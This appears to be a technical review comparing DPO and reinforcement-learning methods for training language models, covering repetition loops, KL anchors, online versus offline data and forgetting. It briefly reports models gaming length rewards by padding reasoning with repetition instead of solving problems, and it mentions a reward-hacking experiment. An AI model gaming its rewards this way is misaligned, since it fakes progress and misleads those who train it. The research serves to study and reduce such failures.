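*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that models could repeat themselves at the end of a response or stop abruptly when certain special tokens contributed to the DPO loss. These tokens mark message headers and the end of a response. The developers hypothesised that DPO pushes the probability of such tokens up and down at the same time, because they occur in both the chosen and the rejected response.

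DPO makes the end-of-response token more likely after the chosen text and less likely after the rejected text. If the model applies the decrease too widely, it will have difficulty stopping, and if it applies the increase too widely, it will stop too soon.

Meta excluded the formatting tokens from the loss and added an SFT term, the negative log-probability of the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2. The same kind of term made DPO usable in the model-organism study, where some models trained without it looped on a single token.

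### Training on an agent's own loops

DPO can also remove loops if the rejected responses are repetitive. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks for an agent with tools. The agent's loop rate was 29.0% with its full history available and 57.3% when it had to summarise its history whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens.

Their method, DeLoop, builds preference pairs from these runs. Each prompt is the history just before a looping action. The rejected response is that action, and the chosen response is the first later action in the same run that differs from it and does not loop. In one run, an agent counting groups of online servers kept searching for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found. The repeated search became the rejected response, and the later action that marked the server became the chosen one.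 No one had to label the actions or check whether the task succeeded.

One pass of DPO on 8,000 pairs, with β at 0.05, cut the loop rate to 6.1%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.00 to 4.67. Scores on separate tests of programming, conversation and instruction following were about the same or slightly higher. Loop rates fell from 42.9% to 12.3% in Qwen3-14B and from 43.7% to 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers trained each model on its own loops.

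A shorter run has fewer opportunities to loop, but this does not explain the whole improvement. In runs that reached steps 5 to 9, the share of those steps that looped fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

At 250 points where a loop had occurred, training raised the share of cases in which the agent declared the task finished from 3.6% to 24.0%, while the share in which it chose the recorded loop-breaking action stayed near 20%. With a learning rate about four times as high, the agent stopped too early. The loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. A low loop rate is therefore of little use without a measure of task success.

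The reduction in looping depended on how the pairs were built. In a control experiment on 128 other tasks, the researchers trained the agent on pairs of random actions from its runs. After about 500 updates, the loop rate was 69.5%, compared with 66.1% before training. A similar number of updates on 1,003 pairs built from loops reduced it to 9.4%. With random pairs, the loop rate rose from 54.8% after one pass through the data to 69.5% after nine.

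These results are compatible with the squeezing effect. The agent used greedy decoding, so the looping action was usually the model's most probable action in that context. Penalising a probable action shifts probability to the alternatives, as in the example where training lowered the probability of token A.

### A likelihood term that brings loops back

Chen, Singh and colleagues found that the remedy used for Llama 3 had the opposite effect. They added a likelihood term with a weight of 1, averaged over the tokens of the chosen action, and trained on three sets of pairs.

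| Training pairs | Loop rate, DPO | Loop rate, DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Loops from CodeGym | 6.1% | 27.0% |
| Loops from CodeGym and two other sources | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| Actions ranked by task outcome | 34.7% | 37.3% |

In the training logs for the first set of pairs, plain DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen action from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the looping action much more, from −40.6 to −132.6. Adding the likelihood term raised the chosen action's log-probability from −43.6 to −3.1, but also raised the looping action's from −40.4 to −28.7. Both actions are tool calls from the same agent, so training it to write one probably made it more likely to write the other. In the plain DPO run, looping fell even though the chosen action lost probability, so likelihood displacement does not always lead to repetition.

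The researchers explain the difference through the strength of the two forces in the loss. DPO pushes the chosen action up and the looping action down with equal weight, β · g, where g starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. The likelihood term adds α/L to the upward push only, where α is the term's weight and L is the number of tokens in the chosen action. The downward push is then a fraction

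β · g / ( β · g + α/L )

of the upward one. With β at 0.05, α at 1 and an action of 40 tokens, this fraction is one half at the start of training. It falls to 0.28 once the margin reaches 1.44, where the run with the likelihood term ended. At the extreme, only imitation remains. SFT on the chosen actions alone gave a loop rate of 37.7%.

The researchers call the likelihood term an anchor, but it differs from a KL penalty, which discourages any movement away from the reference model. The likelihood term is smallest when the policy always writes the chosen response, however unlikely that response was originally. In this experiment, it moved the chosen action's log-probability by about 40 from the reference model, compared with 7 under plain DPO. The result therefore does not show that a KL anchor would cause loops to return.

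Raising β from 0.05 in DPO gave loop rates of 17.7% at 0.1 and 36.7% at 0.2. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original, so it can preserve looping that the original already had. Lowering β to 0.01 did not help either, giving a loop rate of 17.3% and reducing the share of tasks solved to 16.3%.

### Changing only the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's method restricts training to a single token. It finds the first token of the first repetition, treats it as the rejected response, and uses up to 20 plausible alternatives as chosen responses. A KL-like penalty computed on the logits keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to the reference model. In the softmax example, such a penalty would resist the large increase in A's logit that took probability from B and C.

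In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the share of responses with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Liquid AI stopped training once the chosen tokens were likelier than the rejected one in 35% of samples, because longer training often created new loops. There is no comparison without the penalty on the logits, so its contribution is unknown, but it did not reliably prevent new loops when training ran longer.

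### DPO and GRPO on the same agent

Chen, Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of GRPO, for which they give no KL coefficient.

| Training | Training signal | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| DPO | Pairs built from loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| GRPO | Penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
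| GRPO | One loop reward per task | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.53 |
| GRPO | Exact match with a correct action | 52.7% | 25.0% | 14.23 |
| GRPO | Partial match with a correct action | 49.3% | 27.0% | 13.22 |
| GRPO | Partial match, more varied sampling | 32.7% | 27.3% | 11.08 |

Only the second and third rows compare the methods on nearly the same signal, and there DPO left fewer loops. However, the DPO result averages three evaluation runs, while the GRPO result comes from one. On the 250 points where loops had occurred, the two models were almost equal, repeating the looping action in 6.0% of cases for DPO and 5.6% for GRPO, compared with 15.6% before training.

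The poor results in the last three rows reflect the reward more than GRPO. With the exact-match reward, only 2.7% of groups contained responses with different scores, so the model learned nothing from the rest. Partial credit raised this share to 5.3%, and more varied sampling raised it to 20.5%. Looping fell as this share rose.

### Length rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can cause repetition when longer responses earn more reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models with a reward that depended on both correctness and length. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The pressure towards longer responses was greatest when accuracy was low.

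The researchers compared two runs, one with a penalty for repeated n-grams and one without. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and did better on other tests. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, probably because one penalty for a whole response does not show the model which part to change.

A length reward does not always have this effect. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model learned mathematics from a reward for format and length, without access to correct answers. Both this model and one trained on correctness were highly repetitive at first, mainly because they wrote the final-answer marker several times in a row. Repetition, measured as the length of the longest repeated passage relative to the response's length, dropped sharply after about 15 steps and stayed low in both models.

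A repetition penalty can also be too strong. When *HAPO* subtracted the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams from the reward, responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 and 9% on a set of competition problems. The researchers suggest using longer n-grams and a smaller weight, which would penalise necessary repetition less.

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of responses with a negative advantage, so squeezing is possible in principle. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. The policy generates the responses, so it samples a token with a 1% probability only about 1% of the time. But a long response has hundreds of points where an unlikely token could appear, so some penalties will still fall on unlikely tokens.

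### Whether a KL anchor prevents loops

Many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) warns that the policy can then drift far from the original model and collapse into a narrow range of repetitive output. To counter this, it added a repetition penalty that was larger the earlier the repetition began. Training of a 7B model was more stable with this penalty than without it. The comparison included no run with a KL penalty, so it does not show that omitting the KL penalty caused the instability.

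Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) shows that reducing repetition doesn't require an anchor. The share of looping responses was 15.0% after SFT, 4.3% after DPO and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. Whenever the model had produced a looping response, the DPO preference pairs used it as the rejected response. The basic reinforcement learning program had no reference model, but it included an n-gram penalty early in training. The figures do not show which method was more effective, because DPO came first and the final model combined several trained versions.

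None of the reinforcement learning results above compares two runs that differ only in the KL penalty, so they do not show whether an anchor would prevent loops. However, there is reason to expect a small KL penalty to discourage long loops only weakly. Once a loop has started, the reference model would usually continue it too, so each further repetition adds little to the penalty. For example, suppose the reference model enters a loop with probability 0.01 and then continues it with probability 0.999 at each token. After training with a length reward, the policy enters the loop with probability 0.5 and continues it with probability 0.9999. Over 1,000 looping tokens, the total log-ratio is 4.8, of which 3.9 comes from entering the loop and only 0.9 from continuing it.

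With β at 0.005, the penalty for this response is 0.024, which a modest length bonus would outweigh. With β at 0.2, the value Mohsin and colleagues used to help prevent a collapse into short answers, the penalty would be 0.96. A strong anchor could therefore make the policy less likely to enter the loop, but it would also limit useful changes. An n-gram penalty grows with the repetition and does not depend on the reference model.

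## Whether the loss or the source of the training data causes the difference

When GRPO and DPO have different side effects, the difference in their losses is only one possible cause. A developer who replaces DPO with KL-anchored reinforcement learning usually changes at least five things at once.

| What changes | Typical DPO run | Typical anchored reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Widens the margin between two responses | Raises or lowers each response according to its advantage |
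| Anchor | Part of the loss, acting on stored responses | Separate KL penalty on the policy's own responses |
| Author of the responses | People, other models or the policy before training | The current policy |
| New responses | Never | Every update or every few updates |
| Score | A label on each pair | A number from a reward model or a rule |

Five differences with two options each give 32 possible combinations. A plain comparison tests only two of these, which differ in all five respects, so any of the five changes could explain the result, and two changes with opposite effects could cancel out. The runs often differ in learning rate and length as well. Comparisons within one method can have the same problem. In the experiment on reward hacking after conservative DPO, for example, changing β altered both the DPO stage and the later KL penalty.

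The source of the responses is the easiest factor to isolate, because the DPO loss works with responses from any author.

### Online and semi-online DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but trains on new responses from the current policy:

1. Copy the current policy's weights to a generator, a separate copy of the model that only writes responses.
2. Have the generator write several responses to each prompt in a batch.
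3. Score the responses with a reward model or a rule.
4. Form one pair per prompt. With a reward model, the highest-scoring response is the chosen one and the lowest-scoring is the rejected one. With a rule, the pair is a random correct response and a random incorrect one, and the program skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.
5. Make an ordinary DPO update on these pairs.
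6. Repeat, copying the new weights to the generator after every s updates.

Training is online if s is 1 and semi-online if s is larger. If the program never copies the weights again, the training is offline DPO on the initial policy's responses. A larger s saves time because the generator can produce the responses for several updates in parallel. Generating and scoring responses still takes a lot of computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues cut the total computation to about a third by generating responses only for the prompts likely to change the model most.

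Training on new responses from the policy can correct errors that training on stored pairs misses. In the earlier three-answer example, offline DPO could not correct a policy that gave the worthless third answer 89% of the time, because no pair included that answer. If this policy generates eight responses, there is a 53% chance that at least one is the good second answer. In a pair built from those responses, the rejected one would then usually be the third answer, so the update would lower that answer's probability.

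### The Meta and NYU comparison

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with DPO at several values of s. They used mathematics problems, where a rule checked the final answer, and open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users, where a reward model scored the responses. Offline DPO used responses that the same model had written before training, so the DPO runs all started with responses from the same model and differed only in how often, if at all, those responses were refreshed.

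The first three columns show accuracy in mathematics after training on mathematics. The last two show scores for open-ended answers after training on open-ended requests, with GPT-4 models as judges.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | unstable | unstable |
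| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new responses every 5 updates | not run | not run | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on MATH500, 29.9 on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on ArenaHard. Moving from online DPO to GRPO then changed the scores by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9. Online training therefore closed most of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO without a change of loss, and neither online DPO nor GRPO scored consistently higher. Generating new responses occasionally was enough in mathematics, but on ArenaHard, doing so every ten updates produced only about 40% of the gain from online DPO.

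The anchors differed, however. In the open-ended runs, every version of DPO used a frozen reference model and a β of 0.01, so the gain from online training can be attributed to the new responses. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO also copied the current policy into the reference model whenever they updated the generator, while offline DPO kept the original reference. GRPO used a frozen reference and a KL coefficient of 0.001 in both tasks.

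### When the two losses give almost the same update

Copying the policy into the reference model before every update removes the anchor. Both implicit rewards are then zero, the weight on the pair is 0.5, and the update follows

β/2 · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) )

Nothing in this expression pulls the policy back towards the original model. GRPO's update is very similar when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose k of G responses are correct. The version of GRPO in this study subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so without the KL penalty its update follows

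k(G − k)/G · ( average ∇log π(correct) − average ∇log π(incorrect) )

For any one prompt, the two methods push the policy in the same direction on average, but they weight prompts differently. With eight responses, GRPO's factor is 2 if four are correct and 0.875 if only one is, while DPO gives both prompts the same weight. The similar results in mathematics are therefore expected from the formulas, and are weak evidence about how different losses compare in general. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and adding GRPO's loss to the DPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference.

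### Entropy, length and losses on the other task

The entropy, or randomness, of the model's output fell sharply in the mathematics runs under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO. It seemed not to fall under offline DPO, but the researchers may have missed a decline because they measured entropy on the training responses, which the current policy had not written. Entropy fell less in the open-ended runs. A bonus for higher entropy did not reliably solve the problem.

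In the open-ended runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and the researchers corrected for this when choosing which checkpoint to keep. In the mathematics runs, online DPO with a frozen reference model was prone to collapse into very short responses, and its reward fell. Short responses were more often correct early in training, which may have started the collapse. When the reference model was updated along with the policy, training was more stable and length rose gradually.

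Training the model on its own current responses did not protect its other skills. After online DPO on open-ended requests, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on open-ended requests and maths problems together gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on ArenaHard. The researchers ran this test only with online DPO, so it is unclear whether GRPO or offline DPO would have reduced accuracy less.

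### Five explanations tested in 2024

In an earlier study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why online training works better. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four datasets in place of human raters. Offline training used those labelled pairs, while online training sampled new pairs and had them judged by a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. Online training therefore had no extra information about the raters' preferences.

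As the policies drifted from the SFT model, the win rate first rose and then fell under both online and offline training. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence, but the peaks are stronger evidence because Gao and colleagues had found KL divergence a poor way to compare different methods.

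| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data include a wider range of responses | Offline training on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
| The stored responses are too poor | Offline training on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The preference model ranks responses more accurately than the policy does | Comparison of ranking accuracy with win rate | It was more accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
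| The loss contrasts two responses | Training with a loss that does not | The gap remained |
| The policy is too small | Training larger policies | The gap remained |

The most informative experiment changed the order of the training pairs. Offline training on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduces that run. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them completely removed most of the advantage. The advantage therefore depended on training the policy on responses close to those it would write at that point. The test with high-quality pairs supports this, because the finished policy's responses were probably unlikely under the SFT model. In a final experiment, offline training improved when the pairs came from a policy close to the starting one.

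The squeezing effect could be part of the reason, since it is most serious when the rejected response is unlikely under the policy. Tang and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies despite lower ranking accuracy. They ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly, while offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. The winning responses in the stored data became less probable under both kinds of training, most clearly under offline training.

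The policies in the main experiments had only 770 million parameters, and the study did not measure knowledge or skills outside the target task. The Meta and NYU results suggest that the advantage of new responses also holds for a larger, more recent model.

### The same prompts and reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models with DPO, PPO and GRPO under more similar conditions than in most comparisons. They started from eight SFT checkpoints, made from the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. All three methods used the same prompts (about 7,500), the same reward model and eight responses per prompt. DPO ran for about 118 updates, and PPO and GRPO for about 120.

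They call their DPO "on-policy", but the initial model wrote all the responses before training began. By the definitions above, this is offline DPO on the policy's own responses. PPO and GRPO used new responses throughout training. The anchors also differed, with a β of 0.1 in DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001 in PPO and GRPO. The learning rate was lower for DPO when training started from the base models. The comparison therefore holds the prompts and the scorer constant, but not the loss, the anchor or how often the responses change.

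The table shows the published scores averaged over the eight checkpoints. The Chat score is an average of three benchmarks, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Training | Chat | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | PopQA | IFEval | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 42.7 | 63.9 | 25.8 | 60.1 | 8.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.8 | 46.4 | 66.4 | 26.7 | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 31.2 | 46.9 | 67.9 | 27.1 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
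| SFT, then GRPO | 35.5 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 26.5 | 50.0 | 7.8 |

GRPO improved chat the most, and average scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose under every method. The clearest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Scores there were lower after GRPO than after DPO for seven of the eight checkpoints. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which does not reliably judge whether a response follows such instructions. DPO used the same reward model, so this alone does not explain why scores fell more under GRPO.

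DPO also learned less, so a smaller drop in performance is to be expected. Comparing runs with similar chat scores does not settle whether this explains the difference. With reasoning, PPO scored 3.5 points higher than DPO on chat and 1.7 points lower on IFEval for the base Llama model, and 3.7 points higher on chat but 6.8 points lower on IFEval for the base Qwen model. On IFBench, another test of following exact instructions, the averages for all methods were within one point of each other.

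The differences between DPO and GRPO were much larger when training started from a base model without SFT. With reasoning, Llama's chat score was −28.7 before training, −21.1 after DPO and 15.6 after GRPO. Its MMLU-Redux score fell from 26.5% to 14.5% after DPO but rose to 56.2% after GRPO. A base model answers most requests badly, so even the best stored responses used for DPO were probably poor, while GRPO could train on new responses as the model improved.

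Training on new responses did not always raise scores much, though. PPO raised the chat score of the base Qwen model with reasoning only from −20.8 to −19.4, while DPO raised it to 3.7.

In the same paper, results depended heavily on the reward model. When the base Llama model went through SFT and GRPO without reasoning, its chat score was 32.1 with the usual reward model and 8.8 with a weaker one, ArmoRM. The gap between GRPO and DPO with the usual reward model was smaller (32.1 and 19.3). With reasoning, a newer and stronger reward model raised the chat score from 35.4 to 39.0 but lowered MMLU-Redux from 61.7% to 47.7%. If a study compares DPO and reinforcement learning using different reward models, readers could easily attribute the effects of the reward model to the method.

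### Whether new responses reduce forgetting

The evidence that the source of the data causes the difference is strongest in research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal ran a four-way test and found that methods that trained on the current policy's responses caused less forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that even SFT caused less forgetting when it used responses produced during a reinforcement learning run. A KL penalty seemed to explain little of the retention in most of their runs and in the model-organism study.

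*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026) found a different pattern in distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's token probabilities. It compared training on the learner's own responses with training on responses from another source, using the same KL objective and learning rate for both. Average performance on unfamiliar tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the responses made much less difference, and the learner's own responses led to slightly more forgetting in nearly every comparison.

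This does not overturn the earlier results, because a teacher's probabilities give the model much more information than a single example response. A model that learns from the whole distribution may be less likely to memorise particular wording. The result shows that learning rates need to be matched or thoroughly tuned before anyone attributes the difference to the source of the data. With forward KL as the objective, lowering the rate reduced forgetting with little loss of accuracy on the target task. When Chen and colleagues lowered it for SFT, the model also learned less.

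Two methods that train on the current policy's responses can also cause different amounts of forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, a method unrelated to DPO in which the model acts as its own teacher. After training on programming problems, SDPO had the better overall balance between the new skill and scores on instruction following, chat and general knowledge. Since both methods were on-policy, the training signal must also matter.

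### The combinations a full test would need

A limited search found no study that varies the loss, the anchor and the source of the responses separately for DPO and reinforcement learning while measuring side effects. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their experiments do not include DPO. The table lists the combinations a full test would need, with examples of studies that have tried them.

| Loss | Source of responses | Anchor | Tested by | Side effects measured |
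|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Other people or models | Frozen reference | Janiak and colleagues | Factual quality, diversity |
| DPO | Policy before training | Frozen reference | Bhaskar and colleagues | Knowledge, mathematics, exact instructions |
| DPO | Current policy | Frozen reference | Lanchantin and colleagues, open-ended runs | Mathematics, length, entropy |
| DPO | Current policy | None, because the reference moves with the policy | Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics runs | Open-ended answers, length, entropy |
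| SimPO, related to DPO | Other models | None | Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting |
| DPO or SimPO | Policy before training | None | None found | None |
| GRPO | Current policy | KL penalty | Chen and colleagues | Forgetting |
| GRPO | Current policy | None | Chen and colleagues; Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting |
| PPO or GRPO | Stored responses | KL penalty | Beigi and colleagues, as part of a larger method | Rejection of valid corrections |
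| PPO or GRPO | Stored responses | None | None found | None |

Most rows have at least one result, but the studies used different models, prompts, scorers and tests, so comparing rows can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data source. A full design would test every combination of two losses, three sources (other authors, the policy before training and the current policy) and two anchor settings, with the same prompts and scorer throughout. Running each of the 12 combinations at five settings to plot its frontier, with three random seeds per setting, would take 180 training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 GPUs for most of their runs, so the full design would be expensive.

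Reinforcement learning on stored responses is also hard to test fairly. PPO and GRPO are designed for responses generated by the policy or a slightly older copy of it. Responses from elsewhere require corrections for how likely the policy was to generate them, and these corrections can become extreme. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO partly for this reason.

A smaller experiment could separate the effects of the loss and the anchor by comparing DPO and GRPO, each with and without a frozen anchor, on new responses from the current policy. The same β would not make the anchors equally strong, so the researchers would need to tune each one until the models had learned the target behaviour equally well.
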